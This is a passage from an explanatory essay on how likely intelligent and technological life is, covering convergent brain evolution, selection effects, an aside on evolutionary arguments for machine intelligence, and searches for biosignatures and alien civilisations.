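Some parts of these circuits are old, however. Inhibitory neurons, which damp down signals, had changed little between species, whereas most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged. One of the gecko's circuits forms in the same order as in mammals and another in the same order as in birds, so the common ancestor may have had some version of both. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) cites evidence that vertebrates with very differently shaped forebrains share many cell types.

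Recent work has also found similarities between bird and mammal brains. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes layers and columns in bird brains like those of the mammalian cortex, but only in sensory areas. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, used viruses to trace the connections between two visual areas in pigeons. The connections run in both directions, as they do between visual areas in mammals, but mostly from the area that receives visual signals to the other.

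These studies examine how chicks, geckos and mice process what they see, hear and feel, and none of these animals is considered especially intelligent. The studies support the idea that birds and mammals evolved much of their sensory machinery separately, mostly from inherited cell types. The evidence that problem-solving evolved separately still comes mainly from behaviour and family trees.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, also distrust the evidence from behaviour. They argue that psychologists look for abilities humans are proud of, such as planning and reasoning, and have no agreed way to tell whether an animal has them. Researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", using apes as the standard for crows but not the reverse. Barton and Barrett think an animal's mind is so closely tied to its body and senses that there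 may be no general intelligence for different lineages to converge on.

Looking for human abilities is less of a mistake if the question is whether a species could build a radio telescope. But Barton and Barrett also say that whatever makes humans unusual is unlikely to be something other species have less of. If they are right, a crow's ability to bend a wire may not be a step toward technology.

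### Steps that every clever animal inherited

We can estimate the strength of the evidence by counting the origins of problem-solving outside our own line since the first simple nervous systems. Here we assume there have been two, in birds and in cephalopods. The chance of exactly two was 27% if the expected number was two, but about one in 2 million if it was 0.001. Two origins therefore favour the higher figure by about 540,000 to 1. If birds and mammals inherited too much from their common ancestor to count separately, only the cephalopods count, and the ratio is still about 270 to 1. By Carter's reasoning, our own line's success favours neither figure.

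This is strong evidence, but it concerns only one part of the success probability, p, which we can write as a product of three chances:

p = P(simple nervous systems) × P(problem-solvers, given simple nervous systems) × P(technological species, given problem-solvers)

Clever octopuses and crows are evidence that the middle factor is high, but not about the chance of getting as far as simple nervous systems, because they and we inherited the results of the same early steps. The origins of life, complex cells and animals could all have been extraordinarily unlikely, and every clever animal on Earth would still be descended from the line in which they happened. If only one suitable place in a trillion ever got as far as simple nervous systems, we would expect 0.06 such places in our Galaxy, however easily brains improved afterwards.

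In slides on the subject, Shulman raises the possibility that the wormlike ancestor of Earth's clever animals had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Other planets might commonly evolve nervous systems that never produce anything more intelligent than a worm. Observers would arise only where the early design happened to be good, and they would then find clever animals in several lineages that had inherited it, which would make the luck harder to see.

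The planet could have the same effect. Suppose that, among planets with animals, one in a million has conditions that favour large brains, and that clever animals hardly ever evolve on the rest. Nearly all observers would then live on the favourable planets, among other clever animals. Convergence on Earth is therefore evidence that problem-solving evolves readily on planets like ours, from ancestors like ours, but not evidence that such planets and ancestors are common.

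### The missing second technological species

As far as we know, no octopus or crow lineage has produced technology. The probability that life evolves into problem-solving animals can be close to 1 even if the probability that such animals give rise to a technological species is tiny. In that case, our Galaxy could have billions of planets with problem-solving animals and no technological species but us.

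Mills and colleagues doubt that the gap between humans and other animals is so wide. They cite a comparative study that found some precursor in other species for every higher human ability, and note that tool use, creativity and communication all occur elsewhere. But these precursors don't amount to technology, and Powell thinks the crucial difference is *cumulative culture*, in which each generation keeps the inventions of the last and improves on them. Without it, a species is limited to what one individual can discover in a lifetime. Powell says that even humans lacked it for about 99% of their history, although they already had much the same anatomy, cooperated closely and hunted large animals. She concludes that our later success was not inevitable.

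The last part of that history looks more repeatable than Powell suggests. Mayr listed at least 20 human civilisations, and those of the Maya and the Inca arose without contact with Egypt or China. Mayr pointed out that only one civilisation had developed radio, but Sagan replied that Europeans had destroyed the Aztecs before anyone could find out what they would have invented. Because all these peoples belonged to one species, their civilisations are evidence that humans tend to develop complex societies, but not that crows or octopuses tend to evolve into anything like humans.

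The absence of a second technological species today is weak evidence that such species are rare, because the first one to evolve would probably find itself alone either way. Suppose the other clever lineages would together produce one every million years on average, which would be very fast. The chance of one appearing in the roughly 10,000 years since humans began farming would still be only 1%. Humans may also have reduced that chance by taking over the planet and perhaps by driving the Neanderthals to extinction. In other parts of evolution too, lineages that succeed early may prevent later ones from doing the same.

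The absence of an *earlier* technological species is better evidence. Mayr dated higher intelligence among the primates to 15 or 20 million years ago. If technological species arose at a rate of one every million years, the chance that 15 million years would pass without one is about 3 in 10 million. At a rate of one every hundred million years it is 86%, and at one every trillion years it is practically 100%. So technology does not quickly follow the evolution of clever animals, but we cannot tell from the long wait whether the step is fairly rare or almost impossible. An earlier technological species might have prevented us from evolving, and then we could not have found one before us, but that would not explain why the first one came so late. There is also a small chance that we have missed one. Mills and colleagues think the traces of an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of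 years old could be hard to recognise.

We therefore have good reason to expect problem-solving animals on any planet with conditions and early animals like Earth's, but humans are still our only example of a technological species.

### An application to machine intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom were interested in convergence because of an argument about artificial intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had reasoned that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do it too, and fairly soon. This assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one planet with life in 10^1000 ever produces human-level intelligence. Because of the selection effect Carter described, our existence does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve.

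The self-indication assumption (SIA) would support the argument, since it multiplies the odds in favour of easy intelligence by 10^1000 in this example. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this too strong a conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the argument needs support from the rest of the evolutionary record, and convergent evolution provides some. The steps that all animals share matter less to this argument than to the question of extraterrestrials, because engineers can skip many of them. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy.

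Some evolutionary difficulties could remain hidden. Nerve cells might rely on a mechanism that was very unlikely to evolve, and the brains of crows and octopuses might work in ways that cannot be scaled up to human level, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess but do nothing else. The timing of evolution provides a little evidence about the last stage, which began when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees 6 million years ago. If hard steps are scattered at random over Earth's history, more than one is very unlikely to have occurred in that period.

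Even if evolution was not especially lucky, copying it on a computer could be impractical. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. They expected that engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed, but they could not say by how much. They concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument for machine intelligence but do not refute it. Direct evidence from AI systems has since superseded the forecasting question.

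## What searches beyond Earth can show

A separate origin of life elsewhere would be evidence of how often life begins, unlike clever animals on Earth. We would exist whether or not Mars or a planet of another star had life, so the selection effect that weakens the evidence from Earth would not apply to a discovery there. As of December 2026, nobody has confirmed such a discovery, but there are two disputed candidates.

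### How much a second origin would add

In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner also calculate what a separate origin of life on Mars would imply. They suppose that life had half a billion years in which to begin there, and that the average wait, τ, is the same on both planets. With τ in billions of years, the likelihood of the early start on Earth is then multiplied by the chance of life on Mars:

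1 - e^(-0.5/τ)

The likelihood for Earth is divided by the chance that life began in time for us to exist, so it levels off when life is very rare. Our existence did not require life on Mars, so the Martian term has no such divisor and keeps falling as life becomes rarer. It is about 1 in 2,000 if life takes a trillion years to begin on average, and 1 in 2 million if it takes a thousand times longer.

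Given life's early start on Earth, log-uniform priors leave a 12% or nearly 40% chance that the average wait for life to begin exceeds a billion years, depending on the longest wait the prior allows. A second origin on Mars would reduce either figure to about 1%, and so would settle most of the disagreement about where to set that limit. A prior uniform in the average wait heavily favours very long waits, so someone who started with it would still be undecided.

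### When a second case counts

The calculation assumes that life on Mars had its own origin. But meteorites from Mars have landed on Earth, and living cells might have survived the journey in either direction. If they did, life on both planets would share one origin, and finding it on Mars would show that microbes can travel between planets rather than that life starts easily. Martian organisms with our genetic code would probably be relatives of ours. Organisms built on a different chemistry would be much better evidence of a separate origin.

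Mars and Earth formed around the same star from similar material. If something about that material made life unusually likely, a separate origin of life on Mars would lead us to overestimate the chance of life in other planetary systems. Life on a planet of a distant star would be better evidence of how common life is in the Galaxy.

How astronomers found the second case also matters. Life on the first planet examined would suggest that life is common, whereas one success among a million planets would suggest that it is rare. Someone who hears only about successful searches is like the sleeper in the urn example used by Balbi and Lingam, who wakes only when a white ball is drawn and cannot tell how many red ones came out first. A radio message from another civilisation would prove that we are not alone, but the senders would have selected themselves, so we would still have to ask how many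 places had sent nothing.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, account for the number of planets examined. A *biosignature* is a feature that living things may have produced, such as oxygen in a planet's atmosphere. Balbi and Grimaldi assume that the Galaxy has ten billion potentially habitable planets, about 3,500 of them within 100 light-years. Their prior for the expected number of planets with detectable biosignatures is log-uniform from 10^-5 to 10^8.

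If astronomers examined all 3,500 planets and found biosignatures on exactly one, the probability that the Galaxy has more than 100,000 planets with biosignatures would be over 95%. Finding one after examining only a few planets would suggest an even larger number. The lowest value in the prior does not affect this conclusion, just as it made little difference in the Martian example.

Balbi and Grimaldi also consider life that spreads between stars. If life can travel about a thousand light-years, finding it nearby may show only that our part of the Galaxy is inhabited, and the estimate for the whole Galaxy becomes much less certain. Nobody knows whether organisms can survive such a journey.

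### What finding nothing would show

Suppose astronomers choose n suitable planets at random, examine each one reliably and find no life. If a fraction f of such planets have life, the chance of this result is (1 - f)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 - f)^n = 0.05
f = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to -3. The limit is about 6% for 50 planets and 0.3% for 1,000. To lower it to one in ten billion, astronomers would need to examine 30 billion planets, half of the planets in our Galaxy's habitable zones.

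Failed searches can therefore rule out life being common, but they can't show how rare it is. A search of 50 planets would almost certainly find nothing whether life exists on one planet in a million or one in 10^50. In Balbi and Grimaldi's model, a complete search within 100 light-years that found nothing would reduce the chance that the expected number of planets with life in the Galaxy is above one only from 62% to 55%.

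In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to planned telescopes, using a stricter 99.9% limit and several priors. With reliable observations, about 40 failures would rule out fractions above 20%, and about 80 would rule out those above 10%. The table shows what they expect from surveys that find nothing around roughly Sun-like stars.

| Planned survey | Planets examined | 99.9% upper limit |
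|---|---|---|
| Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, smaller version | 6 | 57% |
| The same, larger version | 16 | 28% |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory | 17 to 20 | 26% to 23% |

These surveys could rule out the possibility that life is nearly universal, but they could not show that it is rare. One of the priors is based on counting Earth as a success and Mars and Venus as failures. Angerhausen and colleagues warn that this prior is probably too optimistic, because it ignores the selection effect.

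Missed detections weaken the result further. If 20% of the planets reported as lifeless might have life, the best estimate can never fall below 20%, however many planets the survey includes. Even a 5% error of this kind is a bigger problem than doubt about whether half of the planets belonged in the sample, because astronomers can compensate for that doubt by examining twice as many planets.

The floor depends on treating possible errors as a fixed share of all negative results. If a telescope instead misses one in five planets that have life, the number of missed planets shrinks as life becomes rarer. The 95% limit from 50 planets then rises only from 6% to about 7.5%, and a larger survey can make up the difference. A larger survey would not help with life that no telescope could detect, such as microbes deep underground. Balbi and Grimaldi note that oxygen has been detectable in Earth's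 atmosphere for only about 2 billion years, so a distant astronomer looking for it would have found none here for roughly half of Earth's history.

### A spotted rock on Mars

In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found a potential biosignature in a Martian mudstone called Cheyava Falls. The rock, from an ancient river channel, has small mineral "leopard spots" beside organic carbon. Microbes on Earth can leave such patterns when they consume organic matter, but scientists have not ruled out a non-biological cause, according to Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026).

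Results published in June 2026 strengthened the evidence for organic material. *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the rover's data confirmed large carbon-based molecules in the same rock formation. *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) quotes a description of hundreds of detections in two mudstones as the "most robust organic detection in Jezero crater", the area the rover is exploring. But organic molecules, which are carbon compounds, also form without life. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) explains that scientists would need samples brought back to Earth to determine where these molecules came from.

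Even if microbes did make the spots, biologists would have to show that those microbes were not related to life on Earth. A separate origin would be strong evidence that life begins easily. That would raise our estimate of the success probability, p, for intelligent species, but we would still not know how often life leads to intelligence.

### Disputed gases on K2-18b

K2-18b orbits a small, cool star and is about 2.6 times as wide as Earth. When it passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, where gases absorb particular wavelengths. In 2023 Nikku Madhusudhan and his colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to find methane and carbon dioxide, along with a hint of dimethyl sulfide, which on Earth comes mostly from living things, such as marine plankton. They suggested the planet might have an ocean beneath a hydrogen atmosphere. In 2025 they reported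 stronger evidence, at other wavelengths, for dimethyl sulfide or a related gas.

That evidence amounted to a Bayes factor of about 20, but the comparison included only a few gases. Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues review the objections in *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026). One group found no significant features in the 2025 data, another suspected errors in the detector, and a third found that other molecules, such as propyne, fitted better. In a further analysis, adding dimethyl sulfide to the model improved the fit by a factor of only 1.3. *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18 b and Implications for its Formation* (2025) reports that the earlier hint of the gas disappears in the most complete models.

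The planet may not have an ocean either. Tsai and colleagues can explain the observations with a thick atmosphere and no dimethyl sulfide. *The atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2026) likewise concludes that a hazy, hydrogen-rich atmosphere with plenty of heavier elements fits best.

In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (September 2026), Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues tested whether the disputed features were real. They reasoned that an instrument fault should produce similar features whichever planet was observed. They searched for more than 150 gases on ten planets and found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two other cool planets of similar size, but not on the seven they considered uninhabitable. They conclude that the features probably come from molecules, though they cannot identify which ones or say whether life produced them. The pattern is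 some evidence against an instrument fault, but it does not help distinguish life from ordinary chemistry, because similar planets might well have similar chemistry.

A firm detection of dimethyl sulfide would not settle whether life made it, since researchers have proposed ways to make the gas without life. If life were the source, we would learn that it can begin on a planet very unlike Earth, so we might expect it in more places. But we would learn little about intelligence from plankton, especially if the planet has no land.

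### What the silence rules out

Searches for other civilisations bear directly on p, but so far they have covered very little. In 2018 Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated how much of the possible range of radio signals astronomers had searched, allowing for direction, distance, frequency, strength and other variables. They compared the fraction searched to a hot tub or small swimming pool's worth of water out of all Earth's oceans.

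Timing makes the silence weaker still as evidence about p, because a species may have died out long ago or not yet evolved. Suppose p is 1, so every suitable planet produces an intelligent species at some point in a 5-billion-year period, and each species transmits for 10,000 years. Only one planet in 500,000 would then be transmitting at any time. A survey of 10,000 stars, averaging 0.2 habitable-zone planets each, would cover about 2,000 planets and have less than a 1% chance of including a transmitter.

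The absence of visitors or large structures seems more informative, because a civilisation that spread through the Galaxy could be noticeable long after it began. One such civilisation, starting at any of 60 billion places, might have been enough for us to notice. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10^-11 on the chance that a place produces a spreading civilisation we would notice. If only one intelligent species in a million becomes such a civilisation, the limit on p is a million times higher, at 5 × 10^-5. If none do, this absence sets no limit on p. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it mainly suggests that such expansion is extremely rare.

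This limit has its own selection problem, because a civilisation that filled our Galaxy long ago might have prevented humans from evolving. An empty Galaxy would then be weak evidence against such civilisations, by the same reasoning Carter applied to life on Earth.

The silence also affects what we should conclude from finding microbes. Bostrom argued in *Where Are They?* that finding life on Mars would be bad news, because it would raise the probability that something usually stops life at a later stage, before it reaches the stars. Angerhausen and colleagues make a similar point about surveys that find plenty of simple life but no intelligence.

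Suppose the chance that life begins at a place and the chance that it then produces a civilisation we would notice each have a log-uniform prior from 10^-20 to 1. Suppose also that the silence rules out every combination whose product is above 10^-10. There is then a 57% chance that the second probability is below 10^-10. If we discovered that life begins almost everywhere, this would rise to 100%, because the rarity of life could no longer explain the silence. The discovery would not have to mean that humanity is doomed, since the unlikely step could be one our ancestors already passed, such as the evolution of complex cells.

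### Expanding civilisations and our early date

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and colleagues model what they call "loud" civilisations, which expand, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent others from arising there. "Quiet" civilisations do none of this and are much harder to detect.

Hanson and colleagues begin with the hard-steps model, in which the chance of completing n steps grows as the nth power of the time available. The smallest stars, red dwarfs, can shine for trillions of years. A planet that stays habitable for 200 times as long as Earth has about 300 billion times the chance of completing five hard steps. If such planets are suitable for intelligence, nearly all intelligent species should appear long after today, and our early arrival is strange. Hanson and colleagues propose that loud civilisations will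 fill the universe before most of those later species can evolve. Our date is then ordinary for a species that appears before the universe is full.

Hanson and colleagues' model has three unknowns. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, and the rate at which loud civilisations appear by treating our date as typical of the dates when such civilisations begin. They estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no loud civilisations. Light from an expanding civilisation travels ahead of it, so people it has not yet reached may be able to see it. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would have occupied only an eighth of the region from which it is visible. At 99% of the speed of light it would have occupied 97%, leaving few places where anyone could see it coming. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer that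 loud civilisations probably expand very fast.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilisations already occupy 40% to 50% of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If those galaxies were like ours, there would be at most about one loud civilisation for every 10^15 suitable places. Quiet civilisations could be more common, but we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations turn loud. On this model, the universe contains many intelligent species, but p is extremely small.

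The main objection is that we may not be early. The puzzle depends on planets around long-lived stars remaining suitable for intelligence to evolve. Red dwarfs may be unsuitable because they often have violent flares, which could strip away a planet's atmosphere. If intelligence arises mostly around stars like the Sun, our date needs no special explanation, which removes the model's main support for the existence of loud civilisations. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle disappears if there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than about 50 billion years. Recent estimates based on Earth's remaining habitable time are compatible with one or two steps.

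Our star gives some support to the objection. Most stars are red dwarfs, so if their planets suited observers as well as Earth does, it would be a little surprising that we orbit a yellow star. Kipping called this the "red sky paradox" in 2021. One explanation is that red dwarfs seldom have planets where intelligence can evolve. Astronomers can test part of this explanation by checking whether rocky planets around red dwarfs keep their atmospheres.
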